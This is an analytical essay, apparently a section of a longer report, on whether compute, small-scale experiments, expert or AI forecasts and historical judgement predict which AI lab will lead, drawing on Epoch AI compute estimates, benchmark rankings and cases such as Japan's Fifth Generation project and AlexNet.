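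Settling the question this way will take a long time. An expert who picks the winner from three serious contenders half of the time does much better than chance, but it would take about 32 independent forecasts to make luck an unlikely explanation. At one forecast a year about one race, that is more than three decades. Asking many experts in the same year helps less than it seems, because one surprise can make them all wrong. A quicker test would use separate questions, such as who will lead in coding, mathematics or robotics, and compare forecasts made several months ahead with giving each contender equal odds.

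The skeptics' investment advice needs a separate test. If they are right, an investor who spreads a fixed sum over several approaches and moves money as results arrive should usually do better than one who puts the same sum into the experts' favorite. If the favorite repeatedly did better after costs, that would be evidence against the skeptics.

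## How well compute has matched capability

The compute view is the easiest of the four to check against numbers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 9, 2026) estimates how much compute five American labs were using at the end of 2025. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) compares chips by their peak rate of 8-bit operations, so one Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100s.

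| Lab | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

SpaceXAI is the current name of xAI, and Meta Superintelligence Labs is Meta's AI division. The figures include the chips a lab uses for research, training and running finished models for users, even if the lab doesn't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their chips, while Google and Meta own far more than their AI labs use.

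### How Epoch AI made the estimates

Labs rarely publish a list of their chips, so Epoch AI estimates how many they use from electrical power, spending and company accounts, as its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains. The estimate for OpenAI is among the more reliable because the company has disclosed its total power, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI adds each year resemble what Nvidia was selling at the time, and divides the power among them. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, which is close to the power-based estimate.

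Anthropic's figure rests on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had a motive to make its rival look small. About half of that power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less work per watt than Nvidia's newest, and the result is

1,377 megawatts × 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt = 1.19 million

Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, though the memo implies that it had about three-quarters as much power. Cheaper chips could explain part of the mismatch, as could growth late in the year, which would raise the December power total more than the annual bill.

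For Google, Epoch AI estimates how many chips the whole company owns, how many are running and how many of those DeepMind gets:

4.98 million × 69% × 46% = 1.58 million

The last percentage involves a lot of guesswork and could be anywhere from 32% to 67%. Meta's estimate also involves guesswork, because Meta needs chips to choose posts and advertisements too and doesn't say how it divides them. SpaceXAI's range is narrow because SpaceX has published details of its two large data centers near Memphis. SpaceXAI's figure is slightly higher in the documentation, at 635,000, but the order stays the same.

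### Compute rank against model rank

Anthropic led the Artificial Analysis index of November 17, 2026, with 65 points, followed by OpenAI and Google. Meta's Muse Wonder had 44 points. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI* lists a score of 35 for Grok 4.7, SpaceXAI's best model.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. In the table, d is a lab's compute rank minus its model rank.

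| Lab | Compute rank | Model rank | d | d² |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Google | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Meta | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| SpaceXAI | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squares add up to 6, and with n = 5 labs the correlation is

1 − 6 × 6 / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7

Meta and SpaceXAI are closer on some tests than in their total scores. On the knowledge-work test AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis scored Meta's Muse Wonder at 1659 and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 at 1638. If an index ranked SpaceXAI ahead of Meta, the sum of squares would be 8 and the correlation would be 0.6.

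A correlation of 0.7 is weak evidence when there are only five labs. Five labs can be ranked in 120 different orders, and 14 of those agree with the compute ranking at least this well, so chance alone would produce 0.7 or better 12% of the time. It would produce 0.6 or better 17.5% of the time. With five labs, the correlation must be at least 0.9 to pass the usual 5% test, while 0.7 would be enough with eight.

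The result also depends heavily on the date, and in 2026 the choice of month could make the evidence appear to support or contradict the compute view. In mid-July, Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic at 60, OpenAI at 59, SpaceXAI at 54, Meta at 51 and Google no higher than 50. The correlation between that order and the same compute ranking is 0.1. By early September it was probably below zero. Shao reported that Google's best model was then in tenth place, and scores quoted by the programmer Simon Willison put OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra behind Meta's Muse Spark 1.3.

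The compute ranking is uncertain. The November correlation falls to 0.6 if DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI, and rises to 0.9 if Anthropic had more than DeepMind. Both orderings are well within Epoch AI's ranges.

Nobody could have used these estimates to make a forecast in January, because Epoch AI published them eight months later and drew on documents such as SpaceX's stock-market filing from May. That same month, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* charted OpenAI's compute since 2023 but warned that the evidence was too thin for stable trendlines. Outsiders had to guess in January, as FutureSearch did in its scorecard that month. Its compute ranking put Google first and Anthropic last, and had a correlation of −0.7 with the November results. FutureSearch may have been thinking of the chips a parent company owned or could build rather than those its lab was using,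 but this is the kind of compute ranking that forecasters had at the time.

### Plenty of compute, disappointing models

Meta's Llama 4 is the usual example of compute that failed to produce a leading model. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI group had about 248,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, compared with 209,000 for Anthropic, though both estimates have wide ranges. Meta had recently built a cluster of 100,000 H100s and said it would train frontier models there. It used 32,000 H100s to train Llama 4 Behemoth, twice as many as for its largest model of 2024, but never released it. In 2025 Meta spent about $15 billion to bring in the head of the data company Scale AI and quadrupled its lab's compute. By July 2026 Meta had a competitive model again, but in November it was 21 points behind Anthropic, which had perhaps a fifth more compute.

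Llama 4 failed even though Meta had enough compute. That is a problem for the view that more compute means a better model, but it is consistent with the more careful view that compute is necessary and not sufficient.

xAI looks at first like a success for compute. It had 100,000 chips running at its Colossus site in September 2024 and roughly doubled that within half a year. In July 2025 its Grok 4 went to the top of the Artificial Analysis index, slightly ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Scientific American reported. But by Epoch AI's estimates xAI had started that year with only 203,000 H100-equivalents, about half as many as OpenAI and the fewest of the five labs. It probably had fewer users to serve than OpenAI did, and could put a larger share of its chips into training. If so, Grok 4 is evidence for the value of concentrating compute rather than having the most.

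The pattern reversed the following year. SpaceX's two Colossus sites had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026. Besides renting chips to Anthropic, SpaceX agreed to rent 110,000 to Google from October and made a smaller deal with the neolab Reflection AI. Together the three contracts bring in about $2.3 billion a month. The rentals don't explain SpaceXAI's weak position in November, because after Anthropic had taken its share, SpaceXAI still had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice its December total. In August its Grok 4.6 was level with OpenAI's best model and behind only Anthropic's, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Three months later SpaceXAI was last of the five, and its compute can't explain both results.

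### Less compute, better models

Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute in December 2025 and the top-ranked model in November 2026. Using its compute 1.5 times as efficiently as OpenAI would have been enough to close the compute gap.

The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic may also have been smaller in research compute than in total compute. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve roughly a billion users, which left the equivalent of about 900,000 H100s for research and training. Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training, so it probably had the equivalent of at least 600,000 for the same purposes. This makes Anthropic's rise less surprising, but research compute is hard to use in forecasts because outsiders know even less about how a lab divides its compute than about how much it has.

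DeepSeek-R1 is a harder case, because it matched OpenAI's o1 on some tests with an estimated tenth of the training compute. The estimate for o1 is speculative because Epoch AI assumed, without firm sources, that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and that the reasoning stage added little compute.

Some of the tenfold saving came from general progress in the field rather than from DeepSeek. DeepSeek released the base model for R1 in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year. At that rate, seven months of ordinary progress would reduce it by a factor of 10^(7/12), or 3.8, leaving a factor of about 2.6 for DeepSeek's own skill and for errors in the estimates. At the low end of Epoch AI's range, ordinary progress would explain a factor of only 1.5, and at the high end it would explain almost the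 whole tenfold saving. R1 is therefore good evidence that a later entrant can catch up with much less compute. It is much weaker evidence that a lab with a tenth of the compute can lead, since R1 didn't overtake o1 on most measures and OpenAI was already working on o1's successors.

On January 27, 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell about 17% and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value. Shareholders apparently feared that labs would now need fewer chips. Those who sold that day had confused the cost of matching an existing model with the cost of building a better one. OpenAI ended 2025 with 4.5 times the compute it had at the start of the year. Cheaper training gave labs more reasons to use chips, at least in the short run.

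### Where the compute view does well

The best evidence for the compute view comes from labs outside the top five. In June 2026, Bogaart and colleagues reported that the best open-weight models, those anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January. The gap had widened slightly since the previous October. In cybersecurity, the gap was six to seven months by autumn, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model.

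A lag can be converted back into a compute gap. If effective compute at the frontier grows fortyfold a year, the rate in the earlier example, a four-month lag means the followers have 40^(4/12), or 3.4, times less effective compute. A lag of six and a half months, as in cybersecurity, means 7.4 times less. If the leading Chinese labs have about a tenth of the physical compute, they have made up a factor of about three overall and hardly anything in cybersecurity. This roughly matches Epoch AI's guess that distillation would shrink a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it.

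Test scores have matched compute less closely. Moonshot isn't one of the five labs that Epoch AI believes have the most compute, but its Kimi K3 was third on the Artificial Analysis index in July, three points behind the leader and ahead of everything from Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. When Artificial Analysis introduced a new index in October, the gap between the best model and the best from an open-weight lab grew from three points to twelve. The models hadn't changed, but more of the tests had private questions. Artificial Analysis found the largest differences on a set of very hard academic questions, where Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%. The gap may have grown because the followers had tuned their models to the older tests, which would make the July result misleading. Even so, Kimi K3.1 Pro's total of 46 on the new index was higher than Muse Wonder's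 44 and Grok 4.7's 35.

The Chinese lag and the open-weight lag are also mostly the same observation, because the best open-weight models come from Chinese labs. Besides having less compute than American labs, those labs pay less and earn less. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. Lack of compute is a likely cause of the lag, but nobody has separated its effect from the effects of these other differences. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the gap in capability has stayed steady because the gap in compute has.

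Google attributed the above-trend score of Gemini 4 Argon to more compute and to organizational investment, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google knows what it changed, which no outsider does, but it didn't say how much each cause contributed. It already had the second-largest supply of compute at the start of the year, before its worst months, so a large supply evidently didn't prevent the slump. That supply may have made the quick recovery possible, since a lab with a tenth as many chips would have struggled to train a new flagship by October whatever its managers did.

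### Whether compute follows success

A lab with good models earns money and attracts investors, so it can afford more compute. Some of the match between compute and capability could therefore exist because capability led to more compute, and the order of events is unusually clear in Anthropic's year.

Claude took first place in the Arena votes in February 2026. Rim reported in *Anthropic’s revenue run rate just topped $30 billion* that Anthropic's revenue was running at over $30 billion a year by spring, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Anthropic announced the figure together with a deal for 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity from 2027, to meet demand for Claude. The rental from SpaceX came in May. Anthropic then planned to spend about $6 billion on compute in the second quarter, close to the $6.8 billion it spent in all of 2025, and it spent nearly $10 billion in the third.

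Claude Fable 5 took the lead on the Artificial Analysis index on June 9, about a month after the SpaceX deal. That was too soon for the new chips to have done much of its training, so Anthropic's rise came before most of the compute arrived. The extra compute may well have helped Claude Fable 5.2 regain the lead in November, and by then the estimates from the previous December were badly out of date.

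OpenAI's spending grew more steadily. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. That averages $12.5 billion a quarter, so Anthropic's spending in the third quarter was probably around 80% of OpenAI's, compared with 42% the year before. Over the longer run, Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These growth rates are more useful for forecasting 2027 from compute than who had the most chips in 2025.

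Both labs' budgets depend on what customers and investors already think of their models. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) shows their combined annual revenue rising from $30 billion to $105 billion between January and August. Labs that funded their chips in other ways can help separate cause from effect. Meta paid for its compute with advertising revenue and SpaceXAI with money from investors and SpaceX, and neither had earned much from AI models. If compute alone produced capability, their models should have performed roughly in line with their chips. SpaceXAI did better than that in the summer of 2025 and again in August 2026, but both it and Meta were far behind by November. Google, which also had advertising money, went from tenth place to first in eight weeks. Three companies are too few to settle the question, but their results suggest that buying compute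 allows a lab to compete without securing its rank.

### Sorting the field and ordering the top

On November 17, the three labs with the most compute had the three best models, which would happen by chance one time in ten. OpenAI had the most compute, followed by Google and Anthropic, but Anthropic had the best model, followed by OpenAI and Google. The correlation between compute and capability was −0.5 among those three. It was 0.7 across all five labs only because Meta and SpaceXAI were at the bottom of both lists.

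Compute doesn't explain that division very well either. Anthropic's estimated compute is only 1.2 times Meta's, and the ranges overlap almost completely, so something else must account for most of the 21-point gap between their models. A lack of compute seems to hold back only the labs with a tenth as much as the leaders. They have stayed months behind on broad measures, even when one of them beat a lab that had more compute but was doing badly. Compute has been a poor guide to capability among the five labs, whose estimates differ by less than a factor of three.

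Compute shares would have been a poor forecast of which lab led in November. Suppose someone in January had known Epoch AI's compute estimates and used each lab's share of the total as its chance of leading. OpenAI would have had 28%, Google 26%, Anthropic 19%, Meta 16% and SpaceXAI 10%. Anthropic led, so its forecast, 19.4% before rounding, has a squared error of (0.194 − 1)² = 0.65. Giving all five labs an equal 20% would have produced a slightly smaller error of 0.64.

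## Whether small experiments show which methods will work at scale

Compute doesn't explain the ranking of the leading labs, so their methods probably account for some of the difference. Labs choose among methods mostly by testing them on small models, and the parallel-path strategy depends on those tests being a good guide to what works in full-size models. *Signal and Noise* (2025) calls such testing ubiquitous in language-model development but not always reliable.

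### Predicting a large run from small ones

To predict the final loss of a large training run, a lab trains small models with the same method and records the final loss of each. It then fits a curve to the results and extends it to the planned amount of compute. OpenAI did this for GPT-4, using a power law with a floor. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the small models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after the run began, without using partial results, and came very close to the final loss.

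OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would write working programs for HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. It left out the 15 hardest exercises and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Predictions based on models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. OpenAI recorded these predictions before training ended, but it chose which ones to publish. It acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict. For example, on Hindsight Neglect, a task that asks whether a bet was worth making regardless of how it turned out, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

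Marin, an open research community, publicly registered a forecast of the final loss of a model with 25 billion parameters. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the model and was within 0.2% of the actual loss, according to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*. That is accurate enough to be useful, because by Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, a method that doubles a lab's efficiency lowers the loss by about 3.4%, and one that raises efficiency by 10% lowers it by about 0.5%.

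How accurately small runs predict larger ones depends on the forecasting method. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several ways of using Marin's small runs to predict the loss of seven larger ones. Marin's own forecast had an average error of 0.018 nats (a unit of loss), while a standard Chinchilla-type curve averaged 0.149. The paper's best new method averaged 0.009, but its error on the largest run was 0.032, more than five times its error on the next largest.

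OpenAI and Marin each predicted how one recipe would turn out. Neither trained the rejected recipes at full size, so their forecasts can't show that they had chosen the best one.

### From loss to useful tasks

Customers care about what a model can do, which is harder to predict than its loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined 46 tasks on which an earlier team had tested models of different sizes. Scores on only 18 of the tasks (39%) improved smoothly as loss fell. On the other 28, scores jumped suddenly, rose and fell, got worse, or followed no clear trend. The data came from existing projects, so the 39% figure may not hold elsewhere.

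Even the choice of text used to measure loss can decide which method looks better. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, by how well they answered questions at a given loss. For the same models, RedPajama looked better when loss was measured on web text, and C4 looked better when it was measured on computer code.

### Rankings that change with size

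Small experiments can show a lab which of two methods to choose, even without predicting exact scores, if the method that does better in small models also does better in large ones. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested this for training data by comparing every pair of 25 datasets, using 1,050 models in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. In about 80% of pairs, the dataset that did better at 150 million parameters also did better at 1 billion, and the smaller models took about 2% as much compute to train. Eight ways of predicting results from curves fitted through several sizes were no more accurate for the same compute.

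The better dataset was much easier to predict on some tasks than on others. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, the researchers could predict it with about 100,000 times less compute than the full run. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, they needed almost as much compute as the full run.

An 80% success rate is good for one decision, but labs make many, and a lab that makes ten independent choices at that rate gets all ten right only 11% of the time. Many of the mistakes probably do little harm, since experiments on small models are most likely to misrank datasets that are almost equally good.

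Some rankings reverse after a modest increase in model size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) studies how many times to reuse a limited supply of text. With 35 million parameters, 36 repetitions gave a lower loss than 24, but with 80 million parameters, 24 repetitions gave the lower loss, by 0.139 nats. A ranking can also depend on settings unrelated to the methods. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports that a minor change in the learning rate, which controls how far each training step adjusts a model, can change which dataset looks best in small runs.

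Other advantages shrink as models grow. An optimizer is the rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training, and the inventors of several new ones have claimed to train models twice as fast as the standard optimizer, AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten rivals, all tuned with equal care. The best rivals were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Many of the claims of doubled speed came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. In one popular recipe, correcting the learning rate alone made AdamW twice as fast. *PAN 2* (2026) reports that a newer optimizer's advantage also shrank on image models, halving between 185 million and 1.52 billion parameters.

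Careful researchers can still rank the same methods differently. Wen, Hall and colleagues found that the optimizer Muon beat another, Mars, while *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) ranks Mars ahead. Wen, Hall and colleagues think most of the disagreement comes from differences in how much text the teams processed per training step.

Small tests can also make a good method look worse than it is. A lab that ran only the smallest of the MIT FutureTech experiments would have seen about a quarter of the advantage that the Transformer showed in the largest. Since the gains measured in small runs can be too high or too low, a lab can't correct them by discounting every gain.

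### Better tuning helps, up to a point

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this unreliability to poor tuning. Small models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. When the researchers tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each model size, they could not find a usable scaling law. With 64 they found a rough one, and with 256 an accurate one. Tuning gets easier as models grow. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

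They then tried their approach on the old question of whether a Transformer should rescale its internal signals before or after each main step of computation. Researchers had taken nearly three years to settle on "before". Experiments on models of up to 134 million parameters gave the same answer, using less compute in total than five training runs of a 1-billion-parameter model.

This is encouraging, but Lourie, Cho and colleagues already knew which design worked better at scale. In one extrapolation of their curves, the other design did better at larger sizes. They preferred "before" partly because it was easier to tune and did better within the range they tested. Without that knowledge, a team working in 2018 could have read the same curves differently.

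The approach also doesn't work for choosing data. A lab can compare designs by loss alone when the models learn from the same data, because models with equal loss then have roughly equal abilities. Models trained on different data can have equal loss but different abilities. This limitation matters because better data may, in Epoch AI's view, account for most of the recent progress in efficiency.

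### Whether experts can pick the better idea

Even small experiments take time, so researchers also have to judge ideas before testing them. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) measured how well researchers do this. They took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting around a chatbot's safety rules, removed the results, and asked forecasters which idea had performed better on more benchmarks.

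Twenty-five researchers judged 45 pairs of language model methods. Five people with relevant experience considered each pair, and their majority vote was right 22 times, or 48.9%, about the same as chance. Using only the best judge on each topic would have raised accuracy to 60%, but nobody could have identified those judges beforehand.

Ordinary language models also did no better than chance. The team then trained GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. This system was right on 29 of the experts' 45 pairs (64.4%) and on 77% of the full set of 1,585. When tested on 33 new, unpublished ideas, each paired with an existing method, it was right on 21 (63.6%).

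The experts may have some foresight despite their score. A panel that is right 60% of the time would get 22 or fewer out of 45 about 9% of the time. The team describes these pairs as challenging, and each expert spent only nine minutes on a pair. Someone choosing a project for the next six months would read more and probably run a quick test. The result on unpublished ideas is also uncertain, since guessing would do at least as well 8% of the time. The 77% is much more certain, but it comes from published papers, which seldom describe ideas that failed completely.

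### How well AI models predict experiments

By 2026, the best language models could predict experiment results better than chance without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning tasks. Half of the changes were meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. Five models then predicted the new scores. Removing failed runs left 269 results.

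In the table, R² is the share of variation that predictions and results have in common, from 0 to 1. The last column estimates how much of the best idea's benefit a lab would get, on average, by running only the model's top-ranked idea.

| Model | Right direction | R² | Share of best idea's benefit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 64% |
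| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 36% |

Forecasts this good could save a lot of compute for a lab that has more ideas than it can test. Real proposals may be harder to judge, though, because researchers rarely propose changes meant to make a score worse. All five models also underestimated large changes, which matter most to anyone looking for a breakthrough. When an idea improved the score by two standard deviations, Claude Opus 5.5 typically predicted an improvement of 1.2 standard deviations.

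In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models a description of an experiment and the scores of earlier experiments in the same series, then asked them to predict its validation score. The test used 1,173 experiments from four AI research tasks, some designed by people and others by models. Jaffe and Sherburn divided each prediction error by the usual change in score between experiments. Always predicting that the last score will repeat gives an error of 0.608, and always predicting the best score so far gives 0.561. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of about 0.211, because identical experiments give slightly different results.

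The models have closed half the gap between the first of these simple rules and the limit, which implies an error of about 0.41. Measured from the better rule, they have closed about 43% of the gap. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of the gap from the first rule by October 2030. Jaffe and Sherburn compared people and models at choosing experiments, though they didn't ask people to make these predictions. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert's results using 2.3 times less compute (95% range 1.15 to 4.37).

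In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), models predicted the results of experiments they had designed. Six models read seven new research papers and proposed 415 small experiments. For each one, the model set a threshold and gave a probability that the result would pass it. The average Brier score was 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecaster who knew only how often such experiments passed.

Designing an experiment gave a model no clear advantage in predicting its result. A fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the written plans, did about equally well. The average forecast of all six models scored 0.179, better than the designers' own forecasts. Models also ranked their five proposals from each paper. Their top-ranked proposal was the most valuable one 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick, but taking the proposal they had written first worked about as well. These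 rankings are hard to interpret because AI models also judged which experiments were valuable, after seeing the results. Kanke had no human forecasters for comparison.

### A good explanation is a poor guide

Explaining how something could work is easier than predicting whether it will. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on questions built from 4,760 scientific advances in eight fields. When told the goal and offered several possible methods, GPT-5.4 had a 79.2% success rate at picking the one scientists had used. When asked whether a stated advance would happen by a certain date, no model was right more than 52.6% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. The models also tended to predict dates that were too late, by an average of 9.5 months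 for GPT-5.4.

The yes-or-no result may exaggerate the problem. Wu and colleagues made the false statements by altering details of real findings, and GPT-5.4 was no better at spotting them when the real finding predated its training cutoff. The questions may therefore test attention to small details as much as foresight. The models in this study were also older than those in the October tests.

In *Predictive Credit*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model predict the results of 336 machine-learning experiments, with and without a written explanation of why the planned change should work. They could not confirm that the explanations made forecasts more accurate. In a set of 72 chemistry experiments, explanations reduced the difference between repeated forecasts by 64.5% but left the average error almost unchanged. An explanation taken from a different experiment had nearly the same effect.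 If people respond in the same way, a persuasive account of a lab's strategy could make analysts agree more without making them more accurate.

### From experiments to strategies

None of these tests involved judging a billion-dollar strategy. A full TasteVal run used at most 40 hours on one H100 chip, which would cost about $100 at the price Jaffe and Sherburn assume. Each rTaste experiment was allotted 45 minutes on one chip.

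The experiments also stayed close to existing methods. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 solutions that models had submitted. Most tuned or combined existing methods, and none had a truly new component. Success at predicting these results is therefore weak evidence that someone could judge a whole new approach, such as learning from video instead of text.

Most tests also had a clear score, which a strategy often lacks until its model is finished. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, two models became about half as efficient, though four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The studies of scaling are also limited, because they mostly cover a model's initial training on text. Much recent progress has come from later training by trial and error, so a lab that perfectly predicts the loss after initial training may still misjudge the final model.

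A strategy also has to beat rivals that keep improving, whereas a research idea only has to outperform a fixed alternative. A lab can therefore predict its next model's performance exactly and still lose the lead because a competitor has improved more.

### Who can use this evidence

Labs have most of the useful evidence, because they run the small experiments and rarely publish them. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI showed that its predictions from smaller models had worked, but left out GPT-4's size, training compute, data and method. Readers could see that OpenAI understood its own training process, but they couldn't use the report's scaling curve to predict the performance of a rival's model or the next GPT.

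Outsiders can still make rough forecasts. Before GPT-4 came out, one forecaster combined published scaling laws with a guess at its compute and predicted that it would score 79.4% on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. It scored 86.4%, seven points higher. Assuming no progress beyond the previous record of 75.2% would have missed by eleven points. *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4* lists the forecast's assumptions, including that OpenAI had made no major improvement in its methods. That assumption could work fairly well for predicting the field's progress, but it leaves out the differences in method that would help to rank rival labs.

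Outsiders can also test methods that have been published, but not ones that a lab keeps secret. Models with 4 million parameters take less than an hour to train on a single chip, and Magnusson and colleagues have released all of their models and data. Such tests can show that a popular method helps less than its inventors claim, as they did for optimizers.

Small experiments did not prevent problems with Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth or Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro. The experiments may not have revealed these problems in advance, or managers may have gone ahead despite the evidence.

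## How past bets on rival approaches to AI were judged

Small experiments help a lab choose between two versions of a method. Nobody has found a similarly small test for choosing between whole approaches, such as giving a machine rules or letting it learn from examples, so people have judged those mostly by argument. Enough time has passed to check some of their judgements against the results.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

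In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began a ten-year project to build a new kind of computer that would store facts and rules as statements of logic and use many processors at once to draw conclusions from them. Given a list of parents and their children, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, such a machine can identify the grandparents without further instructions. The project was a bet that intelligence is largely reasoning from knowledge that people have written down, and that this reasoning needs special hardware.

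The Japanese government made its decision after a three-year investigation, whose results were presented at an international symposium of specialists. Many Western observers were alarmed. In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford pioneer of rule-based AI, and the writer Pamela McCorduck published a book warning that Japan could take the lead in computing. The US Defense Department began its own large AI program, partly in response to Japan's project. Much of the alarm seems to have come from MITI's reputation for choosing industries well, which was little evidence of whether logic programming would work.

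Engineers on the Fifth Generation Computer Project built five models of computer, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum. One had 512 processors, and two of the five are now in the National Science Museum in Tokyo. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, put the cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. But by 1992 the computer industry had moved towards cheap general-purpose machines.

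Japan had a large parallel logic machine by 1992, as an observer in 1982 could have predicted from the project's budget and engineers. The machine did not set the direction of computing, but predicting that would have required judging how fast other people's computers would improve. MITI was admired for its patience with long-term plans, but in this case being patient meant keeping to a 1982 choice for ten years.

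### Neural networks before 2012

The main rival to written rules was the neural network, which learns by adjusting numbers until its answers fit a set of examples. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, recounts its early history in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). In the late 1950s, The New Yorker described Frank Rosenblatt's early network, the perceptron, as capable of something close to thought. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest networks had severe limits.

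The best-known example takes only a few lines. A perceptron has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and answers "yes" if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t

where training sets the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. Suppose it should answer "yes" when exactly one input is 1. Then w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t, and t can't be negative, because the answer must be "no" when both inputs are 0. But in that case w₁ + w₂ is also greater than t, so the perceptron wrongly answers "yes" when both inputs are 1.

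Minsky and Papert correctly proved that single-layer neural networks cannot solve a problem that a network with one more layer can. They also doubted, without proof, that more complex networks would achieve much. Enthusiasm for neural networks cooled for over a decade, returned in the 1980s and faded again in the early 2000s.

In the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen claims that everyone who truly believed in deep learning (the use of networks with many layers) in 2010 would have fit in a moderate-sized conference room. Their results were still modest. Networks with one or two million parameters could read handwritten digits, and others slightly improved speech recognition. The believers thought the method was sound but the computers were too small.

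In 1998 the robotics researcher Hans Moravec predicted that a computer costing about $1,000 would match the brainpower of animals between a lizard and a mouse in the 2010s, and a person's in the 2020s. He expected AI to progress much faster once researchers could afford such machines. In 2012 a graduate student, Alex Krizhevsky, trained a neural network called AlexNet on two graphics cards that cost $500 each. It won that year's ImageNet photo-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the next best entry. Most of the field switched to neural networks within a few years.

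Moravec's forecast holds up well, though it was more about when AI would improve than which method would win. The other believers are harder to credit with foresight. Gwern names five people who were right, including Moravec and Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, but doesn't count the people who believed just as firmly in something else, as the Fifth Generation's supporters did. Sutskever has said that the field had the ideas and lacked data, compute and "conviction". Conviction may well explain why he did the work, but in 2010 an outsider could also have found plenty of it among supporters of approaches that failed.

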